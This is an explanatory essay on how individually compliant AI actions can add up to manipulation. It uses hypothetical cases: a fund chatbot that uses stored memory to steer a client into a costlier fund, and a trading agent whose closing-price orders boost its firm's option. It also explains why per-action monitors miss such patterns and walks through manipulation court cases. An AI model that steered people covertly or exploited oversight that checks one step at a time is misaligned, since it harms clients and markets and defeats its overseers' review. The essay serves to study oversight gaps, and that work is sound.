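# When individually acceptable AI outputs add up to manipulation

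## How can a series of acceptable actions be unacceptable?

Many safety checks assess an AI system's outputs one at a time. A system that talks to the same person for weeks, or trades in the same market all day, can pass every check and still move the person's choice or the market's price a long way in one direction. Finance has long had a similar problem because a trader can push a price with real, lawful trades, and courts disagree about when that becomes manipulation. AI systems make the problem worse because they remember earlier conversations, plan over many steps and act faster than a human reviewer can read.

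Suppose a fund company offers its customers a chatbot that answers questions about investing. A client with savings in a cheap index fund uses it over twelve sessions. She asks about inflation, and it answers correctly. She asks why her fund fell in the spring, and it gives the right reasons and adds, truthfully, that actively managed funds sometimes fall less. It saves a note that the fall upset her and brings up the fall again in later replies. She asks about fees only once, and it answers accurately. After the twelfth session, she moves her savings into the company's own, more expensive fund. A compliance officer who reads any one of the replies finds nothing false or against the rules.

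Suppose an investment firm uses a trading agent, a program that places orders for it. In the last half hour before the exchange closes, the agent buys a stock in sixty small orders totaling 4 percent of the day's volume. Every order is genuine, since the firm pays for the shares and keeps them, and none exceeds the exchange's limits or the firm's own. Together the orders raise the closing price slightly, and the firm also holds an option that pays more the higher the stock closes.

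An overseer is whoever judges such a system's conduct, whether a developer, a deploying firm, an auditor, a regulator or an automated monitor. Action-level review means judging each output, order or tool call separately against a rule. A trajectory is the ordered series of a system's actions, together with the responses and stored memory that link them. Trajectory-level review means judging that series as a whole, including its order and cumulative effect. Both invented systems pass action-level review, but it is much less clear how an overseer should judge their trajectories.

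### Passing every check and failing overall

Stewart (2026), in *Ethical Non-Closure Under Agentification*, gives the problem a name and a formal statement. Let T = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) be the series of actions that a system takes. Let C(a) be true when action a meets the requirements for single actions, such as a content policy or a fairness metric. Let V(T) be true when the whole trajectory produces an outcome that nobody should permit, such as systematic discrimination. A system shows "ethical non-closure" if there is some trajectory for which

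C(aᵢ) = true for every i, and yet V(T) = true.

The name comes from mathematics. Even numbers are closed under addition because two of them always add up to another even number, whereas two odd numbers never add up to an odd one. Stewart claims that ethical acceptability is similarly not closed once systems plan, delegate, remember and act, so acceptable actions can add up to an unacceptable series.

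His worked example is a three-stage hiring process. The standard requires the protected group's selection rate to be at least 80 percent of the majority's.

| Stage | Majority pass rate | Protected group's pass rate | Ratio at this stage | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé screening | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Skills assessment | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Interview scoring | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.51 |

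Every stage passes, but if 1,000 people from each group apply, about 461 from the majority get through and only 235 from the protected group, a ratio of 0.51. The ratios multiply because each stage screens only the people who passed the one before. The same thing happens with any threshold below 1 and two or more stages, since multiplying a number between 0 and 1 by itself makes it smaller. Stewart uses the 80 percent figure because it makes the arithmetic easy, and notes that critics dispute its standing as a legal test.

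An employer could fix this particular process without reviewing it as a whole. If each stage had to reach 0.93 instead of 0.80, three passes would guarantee about 0.80 overall. Stage-by-stage review can therefore work here if the threshold for each stage is higher than the threshold for the whole. This requires knowing how many stages there will be and how their effects combine, and the second is harder than it looks. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Kitchen and colleagues, 2017) derives the multiplication rule by assuming that every stage measures fairness among the same people, those qualified for the final job. Real interviewers may instead select on résumés, which would eliminate a capable candidate early if they had never learned to write one. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) studies processes in which later decisions depend on who else survived, as when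 a company hires a team and afterwards promotes its best performer. In such processes, the unfairness can be arbitrarily large after only two stages.

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proved that components that are each fair can combine into an unfair system, in settings such as online advertising. Suppose a web page has one advertising slot, and a grocery advertiser outbids a job advertiser whenever both want it. Two people are equally suited to the job, and the job advertiser bids on each half the time, which is fair. The grocery advertiser bids on one of them 80 percent of the time and on the other 20 percent, because their shopping habits differ. The first person then sees the job advertisement with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, and the second with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, even though neither advertiser treated anyone unfairly. Dwork and Ilvento also found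 that seemingly unfair components can combine into a fair system. An overseer should expect the same of conversations, where one slanted reply among twelve balanced ones may do no damage to the whole.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a theorem about AI agents in a narrower setting. It models agents as holding capabilities, with rules under which several capabilities together unlock another. If one agent holds u₁, another holds u₂, and u₁ and u₂ together unlock a forbidden capability f, then each agent is safe alone but the pair is not. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is familiar and the counterexample deliberately small. The structure does appear to be common. In 900 tool-use records from public benchmarks, 42.6 percent contained a step that needed several prerequisites at once, though these were ordinary dependencies. The theorem concerns what agents can do in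 combination, so it does not apply to the client's twelve sessions, where the assistant gains no new capability.

### When checking single actions is enough

Stewart describes three conditions that, if they hold together, suggest that action-level review may suffice. He offers them as heuristics, not theorems.

He calls one of them auditor observability. Everything that decides whether an action complies must be visible to the auditor at the time, and must not depend on internal state the system has built up from earlier interactions. An assistant with memory can violate this requirement. When it brings up market falls in session nine, the officer reading that reply sees a fair remark about risk but not the stored note from session two. The system can also lack information it needs. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, describe agents that take valid,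 user-approved actions and still break company policy because they can't see a deciding fact, which may be in the session history. When Wu and Gong reread all 600 recorded runs from five frontier models, they changed 32 of the labels they had originally assigned case by case.

Decomposability is the condition that pass or fail verdicts on individual actions determine the verdict on the whole trajectory, regardless of what the actions were or their order. The hiring example violates this condition. An auditor would pass all three stages whether each had a ratio of 1.00 or 0.80, but only the first process is fair overall. Planning makes the problem worse because a planner can choose the order and timing of actions for their effect. For example, sixty purchases would each pass whether they were spread over a day or all made in the last half hour.

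Delegation splits a task between agents whose overseers each see only part of it, so actions that are acceptable individually can be unacceptable together. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, imagine a financial institution that keeps its advisory agent and its trading agent on opposite sides of an information barrier. The advisory agent reads data about a pending deal and then gives the trading agent a task. The trading agent's answer may leave the advisory agent with information from both sides, even though neither agent broke a rule on its own.

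The remaining condition, monotonicity, is that adding a compliant action to a compliant trajectory never creates a violation. It matters more than Stewart's even-handed list suggests. Suppose an overseer can judge unfinished trajectories and has no complaint before the first action. Then any series of compliant actions that ends in violation must have a first point at which it became a violation, and the action at that point passed its check. Non-closure therefore always involves a failure of monotonicity, and the other two conditions help explain why the overseer did not notice. In the hiring process, this point is easy to find because the skills assessment takes the running ratio from 0.80 to 0.64, but nobody could say which of the client's twelve sessions was one too many. Stewart compares such cases to the philosopher Derek Parfit's "harmless torturers", each of whom adds an amount of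 pain too small to matter.

Some systems meet all three conditions. Stewart's example is a spam filter that classifies each email independently, keeps no memory of past decisions and does not affect its own later behaviour. Reviewing its decisions one by one is adequate.

An obvious reply is to give the check more information. Kaptein and colleagues formalize this with a policy function that takes the agent's identity, the path so far, the proposed next action and a record shared across agents, and returns the probability that the action would break a policy. An ordinary permission check is the special case that ignores the path. Reading a database is harmless on its own, and so is sending an email, but a check that takes the earlier read into account can stop the email. The overseer still rules on one step at a time, but does so using the history of earlier steps.

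The reply is a good one, and it shows that non-closure is a property of a check and a standard together, not of an AI system alone. If a check approved every action, every bad trajectory would be an instance of non-closure. But the reply cannot supply the standard. In the database example, someone has already decided that confidential data must not leave the company. In a similar case from *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), a scheduling program for a 5G phone network gradually lowers the priority of public-safety traffic. Each reallocation passes its local check, but the network then misses a mandated recovery time, which is the standard in that case. Stewart calls C and V conceptual placeholders, and nobody has yet specified V for the client's savings or the closing price.

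### Steering and manipulation

Steering is a neutral term for moving a person's beliefs or choices, or a market's price, in a consistent direction. Manipulation is steering that an overseer has grounds to condemn. V should not be true of every trajectory that steers somebody, because that would condemn a great deal of ordinary behavior.

Large trades show this most exactly, because economists and physicists have measured how far they move prices. An investor who wants a large block of shares usually splits the purchase into many small orders, as the trading agent does. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, examined the orders of every trading account in all liquid stocks on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over eight years. They treated each unbroken run of buying, or of selling, by one trader as a single split order. Its average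 effect on the price followed

I / σ ≈ c × (Q / V)^½,

where I is the price movement, σ the stock's daily volatility, Q the size of the whole order, V the day's trading volume and c a constant that averaged 0.84 across stocks. The measured exponent averaged 0.489 over 2,299 stock histories, and the gap from one half is about what their method's small bias would produce.

For an order of 4 percent of daily volume, the formula gives 0.84 × 0.2, or about a sixth of a day's volatility. If the stock typically moves 2 percent a day, that is a third of one percent. *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law*, a 2026 simulation study, reproduces the mechanism. Fast traders refill the order book between the small orders, so no single order moves the price far, and the total effect is the sum of many small price changes. Because the formula doesn't depend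 on the buyer's motive, a pension fund that buys 4 percent of the volume to invest its members' contributions should expect much the same movement as the trading agent.

Teaching also steers people. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) consider a system that learns in what order to set mathematics exercises so that students improve. The system has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless if it didn't act on it. They offer this example as an objection to proposals to classify all intentional influence as manipulation. Honest advice is similar to teaching in this respect. A human adviser who needs twelve meetings to talk a client out of a bad investment has steered her, and she may well be grateful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes "rational persuasion" as influence through honest and rational arguments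 that leaves a person authentically endorsing her new beliefs.

A trajectory can be manipulative even if every statement in it is true. Carroll and colleagues point out that someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can tell him about real recent crashes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) allows that someone may manipulate with accurate information by choosing what to present. This is still wrong even though every adviser has to select something. The entry gives the example of a crowded subway car, where bumping is unavoidable, but a passenger still does wrong if he uses the crush to bump a rival candidate out of the door and make him late for his job interview.

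### Four marks of manipulation

Carroll and colleagues reviewed earlier definitions of manipulation and found that they draw on four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Each feature is relevant to the two invented cases, but each has problems as the test for when steering becomes manipulation.

A system has an incentive to influence a person when doing so raises the reward it receives in training. If the fund company trained its assistant on sales, the assistant had this incentive. Longer horizons add to the danger, since a recommender system cannot addict anyone in one step but might over many. Still, a system may never learn to exploit its incentive, and a system with random settings could, by an extraordinary fluke, manipulate someone without having any incentive to do so.

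Intent is meant to distinguish chance behaviour from behaviour a system produces reliably. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they make no claim about machine minds. If the definition of manipulation doesn't require intent, it includes a random trial during learning that happens to be covert and harmful. But requiring intent means the overseer needs a way to measure it, and researchers hadn't agreed on one when Carroll and colleagues wrote.

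Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation likely requires it. If she knows about the influence and agrees to it, they call it persuasion, and if she knows and does not agree, coercion. These categories seem too neat, because people commonly call nagging manipulative, though a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. Guilt trips and peer pressure raise the same difficulty. It is also unclear what a person has to be unaware of. The client knows that she is talking to the fund company's chatbot, but not that it kept a note of her distress or that the note shaped what she read afterwards. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any answer will hold across contexts.

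Harm is hard to measure, though it looks like the simplest of the four. One definition counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off on balance without it. Applying that definition requires a baseline of what would have happened without the system's influence, which is hard to establish because people's views and preferences change all the time anyway. Harm may not be necessary for manipulation either. In the encyclopedia's example, a friend manipulates a woman into keeping her own resolution to leave an abusive partner. Plausibly, he was right to do it, but some honest method would have been better. For the investment client, a test based only on outcomes would depend on whether her new fund happened to beat the old one.

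Recent definitions weight these marks differently. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from the user. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) focuses on the process instead, and requires that the influence deliberately circumvent or degrade the target's capacity to reason. If the fund company states on every screen that it earns more when clients choose its own fund, its objective is arguably not hidden, which counts against manipulation under the first definition. The disclosure does little to settle the question under the second, which depends on whether twelve sessions of well-chosen true statements circumvented the client's reasoning or only informed it.

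Both definitions assume a human target, so they fit the trading agent badly. A price has no beliefs to subvert. Other traders have beliefs, but they can see that someone is buying the stock. They can't see the agent's option. The loss may fall on whoever sold that option, who may not have traded the stock at all that day.

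## Can ordinary trades manipulate a market?

Open-market manipulation means moving a price through real, individually lawful trades, without false statements or sham transactions. The trading agent that buys stock before the close may be doing this. Daniel Fischel and David Ross argued in *Should the Law Prohibit "Manipulation" in Financial Markets?* (1991) that the law should leave such trading alone, partly because anyone who tries it will lose money. Their argument holds up fairly well for a trader who only buys shares and sells them again, but it fails if the trader also has a linked position, which is a holding elsewhere that gains when the price moves, such as the firm's option.

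### How an order moves a price

Most stock trading runs through electronic order books. A standing bid commits someone to buy up to a certain number of shares at a stated price, and a standing offer commits someone to sell. The difference between the highest bid and the lowest offer is the spread. An investor who wants shares immediately sends a market order, which the exchange matches with the lowest offer. If the order is for more shares than that offer covers, the rest goes to the next offer, at a higher price. The price change that an order causes is called its price impact.

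An order can also move the price without using up any offer, because dealers learn from it. These dealers are firms, mostly high-frequency traders, that post bids and offers all day and hope to earn the spread. Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg (2018) explain in *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation* that a dealer in an anonymous market never knows whether the next buyer has better information about the company. An informed buyer accepts an offer only when the stock is worth more than the offer price, so dealers lose money to informed buyers on average. They make it back from uninformed traders, who pay half the spread on each trade.

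A buy order might come from someone with good news but not from someone with bad news, so a sensible dealer raises its estimate of the stock's value after every purchase. Suppose a stock will turn out to be worth either $99 or $101, with equal probability. One trader in ten knows which, and the other nine buy or sell at random. If the stock is worth $101, the next order is a purchase with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. If it is worth $99, the probability is 0.45. A purchase therefore raises the chance of $101 from 50 to 55 percent, and the stock's expected value from $100.00 to $100.10. The dealer has to ask at least $100.10 for that first sale, or it will lose money on average. A second purchase raises the expected value to about $100.20. This is a simplified version of a model that the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published in 1985.

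The price in this example rises even if both buyers were guessing, which makes open-market manipulation possible. A manipulator has no special knowledge of the company but benefits because the dealers suspect she might.

### Buying high and selling low

*Is Stock Manipulation Bad?* (Yadlin, 2001) summarizes a legal argument and an economic one from Fischel and Ross. The legal argument is that fraud requires bad conduct as well as bad intent, and a real purchase at a real price is not bad conduct. The economic argument is that a ban would do more harm than good, because trades barely move prices, manipulation loses money, and courts can't reliably tell a manipulator from an investor.

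Fischel and Ross thought trades barely move prices because shares in a large company have close substitutes. If somebody bids up one stock, its holders will sell and buy another with similar prospects. Even if the price does rise because dealers think the buyer is informed, they should also think she is informed when she sells, and lower their quotes by as much as they raised them. She buys at the offers as the price rises and sells at the bids as it falls, so she loses the spread. Fischel and Ross called manipulation "self-deterring" for this reason.

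A hypothetical trader sends a hundred orders to buy 500 shares each. Each order raises the price by half a cent, so the price climbs from $100.00 to $100.50. She pays an average of $100.25 for 50,000 shares, and how much she makes depends on what happens next.

| After the purchases | Average sale price | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| The price stays at $100.50, and her selling lowers it to $100.00 | $100.25 | $0 |
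| The price falls back to $100.00 before she sells, and her selling lowers it to $99.50 | $99.75 | −$25,000 |
| The price stays at $100.50, and her selling lowers it only to $100.25 | $100.375 | +$6,250 |

More generally, let U be the rise while she buys, R any fall before she starts selling, and D the fall while she sells. Her average purchase price is U/2 above the starting price, and her average sale price is U − R − D/2 above it, so her profit per share is

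(U − D)/2 − R.

If buying and selling move the price equally, the first term is zero, and her best case is that nobody notices the lack of news before she closes her position. These figures also leave out her trading costs. A one-cent spread would turn the break-even case into a $500 loss.

Verstein (2015), in *Benchmark Manipulation*, sets out further costs as part of the sceptics' case. Thinly traded stocks are the easiest to move, but they also have the widest spreads. In his example, a dealer would buy a stock at $51.24 and sell it at $54.00, so a manipulator would have to raise the price by about 5 percent just to break even. She also has to tie up capital in a single asset and risk its collapse. The Hunt brothers, two Texas oil tycoons, once owned about half of the world's deliverable silver and lost most of their family's wealth when the price halved in one day.

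### When selling moves the price less than buying

Fox and colleagues reject the claim about substitutes because a dealer has to treat any anonymous order as possibly informed. They accept that a trader who faces symmetric price impact can't profit from her trades alone. But price impact varies over time, and a trader can make money if she can predict that her sales will move the price less than her purchases did, as in the $6,250 case above.

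Fox and colleagues give the example of a manipulator called Mani, who buys 1,000 shares a day for ten days. Each day's purchases push the dealers' quotes up by ten cents, taking the bid from $10.00 to $11.00. He then sells 1,000 shares a day for ten days, which pushes the quotes down by only five cents a day, and makes about $2,000. The dealers lose that $2,000, and they lose again when the price, now fifty cents too high, drifts back as other traders work out that there was never any news. Dealers who expect this to happen from time to time will widen their spreads, so trading the stock costs everyone more. Fox and colleagues think this damage to liquidity, meaning the ease of trading cheaply, often matters more than the temporarily wrong price.

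The difficulty for Mani is knowing in advance that his purchases will move the price more than his sales. He could buy just before a company announces its earnings, when dealers are especially worried about insiders and react strongly to every order. After the announcement they relax, and he can sell with less impact. But if insiders are trading, there is an even chance that they are selling while he buys, which would leave him holding a large number of shares when the bad news arrives.

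He might also look for stop-loss orders, which are instructions to buy or sell automatically once the price crosses a set level. If many stop-loss purchases are set just above the current price, his buying will trigger them and push the price up further, but his selling may not trigger anything comparable. Or he might look for a fragile order book, with few offers near the current price and nobody quick to replace them. Both conditions are mostly hidden, so he would have to test for them by trading.

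Some evidence suggests that traders do this. Fox and colleagues discuss a working paper by the economist Adam Clark-Joseph, who found eight high-frequency firms in the market for S&P 500 futures that regularly lost money on small orders and sometimes made a lot on large ones. He interprets the small orders as tests of whether the market was fragile. His interpretation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

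A stranger case involves bonds that convert into a fixed dollar amount of stock at the market price on the day of conversion. Suppose an investor holds such a bond worth $250,000 when the stock trades at $10. She sells 50,000 borrowed shares, which drives the price down to $5, and collects an average of $7.50 each, or $375,000. At $5 a share, her bond converts into exactly the 50,000 shares she owes, so she doesn't have to buy shares in the market and push the price back up. Fox and colleagues cite a study of 467 such bonds from the 1990s, in which the issuers' stock fell by an average of 34 percent over the following year. The issuers may have been in trouble already, so manipulation may not explain the whole fall.

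Fox and colleagues conclude that predictable asymmetry is real but relatively infrequent. On that view, Fischel and Ross were wrong that manipulation through trades alone can never be profitable, though they were not very far off about how often it is.

### A gain somewhere else

In *$850,000 in Six Minutes*, Thel (1993) replied to Fischel and Ross by explaining how someone can move a price briefly and profit from the move elsewhere. By Yadlin's summary, he argued that an informed investor does not want to move the price, because she wants to buy as cheaply as possible. Other people know this, so they assume a reported price results from buyers seeking low prices and sellers seeking high ones. Someone who buys in order to raise the price therefore misleads everyone who relies on it, even though the purchase is real. This also answers the legal argument, because it shows that the trade itself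 can deceive.

The title comes from *United States v. Mulheren*. The financiers Ivan Boesky and Carl Icahn owned 6,715,700 shares of the conglomerate Gulf & Western, whose chairman would buy them back only at the current exchange price, which was $44.75. According to Boesky, he told the trader John Mulheren that "it would be great if it traded at 45." Mulheren's firm soon bought 75,000 shares in one morning, and the price reached $45. Within ten minutes, Boesky and Icahn called the chairman and sold their shares for $1,678,925 more than they would have received at $44.75. About half of the gain was Boesky's. The stock closed at $43.63, and Mulheren's firm lost $64,406. A jury convicted Mulheren, but an appeals court threw out the conviction in 1991.

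This scheme did not require an asymmetric price response. The trades lost money, as Fischel and Ross would have predicted, but the side deal made about 26 times what they lost.

The same thing happens to the invented trader if she holds a linked position of 200,000 units, each paying her the stock's price when her buying ends. Settlement at $100.50 instead of $100.00 earns her an extra $100,000. Even in the worst case in the table, where she loses $25,000 on the shares, she is $75,000 ahead. She breaks even with a linked position of 50,000 units, the same number as the shares she bought. If she keeps the shares instead of selling them, as the trading agent's firm does, her loss is only $12,500 on paper once the price returns to $100.00. Some options require an even smaller price movement. In *United States v. Phillips*, for example, a hedge fund manager's option paid out if an exchange rate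 fell past a set level.

The two sides were closer on this point than the titles of their articles suggest. Verstein notes that Fischel and Ross conceded that manipulation is less self-deterring when a contract depends on the price, and that Thel thought schemes without such a contract were much more likely to be self-deterring. Fox and colleagues point out that *Mulheren* is not a counterexample to the claim that trades alone are unprofitable, because the profit in that case came from the side deal.

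Linked positions are extremely common. Verstein mainly argues that modern contracts refer to benchmarks, published figures that stand in for "the price" of something, and that these are much easier to move than the whole market. When he wrote, exchange-rate benchmarks used trades from one venue during a two-minute period. A trader could buy aggressively on that venue during those two minutes, sell elsewhere, and collect on every contract that cited the benchmark. Closing prices have a similar weakness. Fox and colleagues cite research finding that US equity mutual funds, excluding index funds, beat the S&P 500 by 0.5 to 2 percentage points on the last day of a quarter, when investors judge their managers, and did worse than the index on the following days. Another study they cite estimates that about 1 percent of closing prices on North American exchanges are manipulated. That estimate is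 projected from only 184 prosecuted instances, and Fox and colleagues call it perhaps speculative.

It is less obvious who is harmed. Because the price response is symmetric, dealers lose nothing on average and have no reason to widen their spreads. Other buyers that morning pay too much, but other sellers gain the same amount. The loser in *Mulheren* was Gulf & Western, which could have protected itself by agreeing to pay the average price over a whole day. *Legitimate Yet Manipulative* (2019) reports that a key reason a court dismissed *CFTC v. Wilson and DRW* was the lack of any account of how such trades harm the market. Fox and colleagues answer that manipulation makes it riskier to write any contract that refers to a market price, and that a regulator can police manipulation more cheaply than every pair of contracting parties can.

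Yadlin doubts that manipulation always does harm. In 1926, General Motors wanted to merge with Fisher Body, a maker of car bodies, and planned to dump Fisher's shares so that it could offer a lower price. GM's president thought the shares were overvalued. If he was right, the plan would have made the price more accurate. Yadlin also examined 45 stocks that featured in Israeli manipulation indictments and found that the 22 most heavily traded ones went on to outperform, perhaps because the manipulators knew they were undervalued. He suggests that Boesky, too, may have believed that Gulf & Western was worth more than $44.75. The stock closed at $43.63, which is weak evidence against this. Even if a trader is right about a stock's value, that doesn't seem to justify secretly arranging the price at which somebody has agreed to buy it from him.

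### What the orders leave out

Each of the hundred orders moves the price by half a cent, so a rule that blocks any order with an impact of more than one cent would allow them all. A monitor that added them up would detect a 50-cent rise and, after the sales, a loss of $25,000. It would detect the same pattern from a trader with no linked position who bought the shares on a hunch and sold them after the price fell back. Trajectory-level review cannot distinguish the two traders if the trajectory contains only orders.

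Persistent losses are at least a reason to look further. In *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation*, Ledgerwood and Carpenter divide a scheme into a "trigger," the loss-making trades that set a price, a "target," the position that benefits, and a "nexus," the price that connects them. They are consultants who want regulators to analyze cases this way, but they acknowledge that people lose money on trades for reasons "ranging from stupidity to the need for immediate liquidation," and that a trader can nearly always describe beliefs that would make her trades sensible. They think it may be very difficult to prove a motive from trading data without emails, recordings or a whistleblower.

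Fox and colleagues are more optimistic. They would punish anyone who buys shares just before the share price fixes the value of a linked position they hold, because the buyer is very unlikely to want the shares for another reason at that moment. That seems right for a private buyback at eleven in the morning. It is less convincing for the closing price, since index funds routinely trade at the close because investors measure them by that price. In both cases, the overseer needs to know what the trader holds and when it settles, and neither fact appears in the orders. This matters for software too, since learning agents have found the same strategy in simulated markets.

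A compliance officer who compared the trading agent's purchases with its firm's holdings would find the option. The same comparison at Mulheren's firm would have missed the block of shares that gained value, because Boesky and Icahn owned those shares. The prosecution had to build its case around the conversation between Boesky and Mulheren.

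## Should intent decide?

The federal appeals court that threw out Mulheren's conviction assumed, with "misgivings" and without deciding the question, that buying shares solely to move their price is illegal. It then held that the prosecution had not proved this was Mulheren's sole purpose. The assumption is an intent test, a rule that classifies a series of actions by the purpose behind it. The same court, the Second Circuit, has since adopted such a test, and in 2025 it upheld a criminal conviction that depended on it.

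An intent test appeals to overseers because it lets them condemn a series of actions without finding fault with any single one. It is less clear whether anyone can apply the test fairly, especially to people who don't disclose their purposes.

### Ten minutes before the close

In *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Masri* (2007), Richard Holwell, a federal trial judge in New York, had to decide whether manipulative intent alone can make real trades illegal, a question the appeals court had avoided.

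Moisés Saba Masri was a Mexican investor who had sold put options on 860,000 shares of the broadcaster TV Azteca. A put option lets its owner sell shares to the option's seller at a fixed price, in this case $5. If the stock stayed below $5 until the options expired, Saba might have to pay about $4.3 million for shares that were worth less. On August 20, 1999, the last trading day before expiry, he phoned his broker and ordered TV Azteca shares. The broker bought 200,000 in seven orders during the final ten minutes of trading, three quarters of all the buying that day. The stock closed above $5, and nobody exercised the options.

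When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued, Saba's lawyers argued that a real purchase involving no lie or sham cannot be manipulation, whatever the buyer intended. Two appeals courts had disagreed on this point in 2001. In *GFL Advantage Fund v. Colkitt*, the Third Circuit required, in addition to intent, that the trader put inaccurate information into the market or create a false impression of activity, for example by selling secretly through somebody else. In *Markowski v. SEC*, the D.C. Circuit accepted that manipulation can be illegal "solely because of the actor's purpose."

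Holwell sided with the D.C. Circuit. He found no basis for the extra requirement in the statute, and he thought it would prevent the law from covering deliberate distortion of prices. He also cited a 1934 congressional report, under which an investor may lawfully buy a large block of shares knowing that the purchase will raise the price, but may not buy in order to raise it. Holwell quoted Fischel and Ross, who had written that the only sensible definition of manipulation "focuses entirely on the intent of the trader." He accepted their definition but not the conclusion they used it to support, that manipulation should not be banned at all.

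Holwell then had to address mixed motives, because Saba said it had good investment reasons for the purchase. He held that the SEC must prove that Saba would not have bought the shares without the manipulative intent, and he gave three reasons. First, the Second Circuit had been uneasy about punishing even a trader whose only purpose was to move the price, so it would surely object to punishing one who had other purposes too. Second, a purchase that would have happened anyway does not distort the price. Third, because intent is so ambiguous, a looser rule might deter lawful trading. The second reason seems the best, because it ties the test to a harm. If the same orders would have arrived at the same moment without the bad purpose, the price would have been the same too.

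Holwell thought the SEC's evidence was weak but sent the claim against Saba toward trial. He never found that Saba had manipulated anything. He dismissed the claim against the broker because nothing showed that the broker knew about the $5 options. An intent test can therefore treat two people differently for the same seven orders, and if someone splits a scheme among uninformed helpers, that person may be the only guilty party.

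### A lawful hedge and a lawful sale

The Second Circuit was moving toward the same view in its own cases. ATSI Communications had accused investors of buying its convertible preferred stock, aggressively selling borrowed shares of its common stock, and then converting the preferred stock to cover those sales. Walker (2007) wrote for the court in *ATSI Communications, Inc. v. Shaar Fund, Ltd* that selling borrowed shares, even in high volumes, is not manipulative unless it is combined with something that gives a false impression of how other people value the stock. But he added that in some cases a guilty state of mind "is the only factor that distinguishes legitimate trading from improper manipulation."

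Judge Walker relied on that sentence again in the Second Circuit's *Set Capital LLC v. Credit Suisse Group AG* (2021). Credit Suisse had sold investors notes that gained value when the stock market was calm and lost value when it was turbulent. On turbulent days the bank hedged against losses by buying futures contracts that rose with turbulence. These contracts were in short supply, and on three occasions the bank's own buying had pushed their price up, and therefore the notes' value down, by more than the turbulence alone would have done.

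According to the investors, Credit Suisse saw an opportunity in this. In late January 2018 it offered 16,275,000 more notes, and within days it had issued at least 4.2 million of them. On February 5 the stock market fell 4.1 percent, and the notes fell from about $108 at the start of the day to $72.59 at the close. In the next fifteen minutes, the bank bought more than 105,000 futures contracts, about a quarter of the market. By the time it finished buying, the notes were worth just over $4. The collapse triggered a clause that let the bank redeem every note. Investors lost about $1.8 billion, and they estimated the bank's profit at $475 million or more.

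Issuing notes and hedging are both lawful, and the bank had warned investors that it would hedge. The Second Circuit agreed that hedging alone is not manipulation, even when it is heavy enough to move the price. But the investors alleged that the bank had issued the extra notes to make its later hedging more destructive. The judges held that if this was true, it was no defense that the trades were visible and otherwise legal. A compliance officer who reviewed the January note sale and the February hedge separately would have seen two ordinary transactions, because only the alleged purpose connected them. The judges also weighed the evidence of that purpose as a whole, as Supreme Court precedent requires, rather than requiring each fact to be enough to prove the case by itself.

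This was an early ruling, and the court had to assume that the investors' allegations were true. The judges also insisted that manipulation still requires some misrepresentation or nondisclosure, because market participants who know everything about a trade are not deceived by it. This sounds close to the Third Circuit's extra requirement, but it excludes very little if an undisclosed plan is enough to satisfy it, because hardly anyone announces a plan to manipulate a market.

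### Through 12.50

The facts in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Phillips* (2025) are unusually clear because most of them are recorded in the defendant's own writing. Neil Phillips co-founded Glen Point Capital, a British hedge fund. In October 2017, a dollar bought about 14 South African rand. Phillips expected Cyril Ramaphosa to become leader of South Africa's ruling party in December and the rand to strengthen as a result. His fund paid about $2 million for an option that would pay $20 million if the dollar fell below 12.50 rand at any moment before the option expired in early January.

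He was nearly right. Ramaphosa won on December 18, and the dollar fell to 12.52 before climbing back to around 12.80. Two days later Phillips told an employee that the option still had a couple of weeks to run but "it'd be really nice if we could get it done." He said that if the rate reached 12.55, they should push it through 12.50 that night, but it didn't fall that far.

At about two in the morning on December 26, Phillips logged on to a trading platform from South Africa and contacted a banker in Singapore. American and European markets were closed for Christmas, and he acknowledged on the phone that there was "no liquidity." He told the banker his aim was to "trade thru" 12.50, and asked him to sell dollars at whatever price buyers offered. The first $25 million moved the rate from about 12.58 to 12.5675. The banker sold another $50 million, then $200 million, then more in batches of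 $100 million. In less than an hour he had sold $725 million, and the rate touched 12.499. Phillips told him to stop and asked for proof of the price.

The fund now owned about 9 billion rand that it did not want, and the rate had risen back to 12.545. Even if the fund had bought every rand at 12.499, the worst rate of the night, selling them all at 12.545 would have lost only about $2.7 million, ignoring the effect of its own selling on the rate. The option paid $20 million, so, as in *Mulheren*, the trades could lose money while the scheme as a whole made a large profit.

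Luckily for Phillips, the dollar had fallen to 12.2678 rand by December 28, so he could have sold the rand at a profit. But the fund had another option that would pay out if the rate fell below 12.25, and he told the employee that they might need to "do a job on it." The employee authorized a trader to sell up to $100 million. The rate crossed 12.25 after the trader had sold $35 million, and Phillips stopped the selling. A few hours later he had the employee sell most of the rand.

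A New York jury convicted Phillips of commodities fraud and acquitted him of conspiracy. The sentencing guidelines range was 78 to 97 months in prison. The judge imposed time served, two years of supervised release and a $1 million fine, partly because Phillips had already spent a month in harsh conditions in a Spanish prison and because the estimated loss of $18 million overstated how serious the offense was.

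### Two purposes at once

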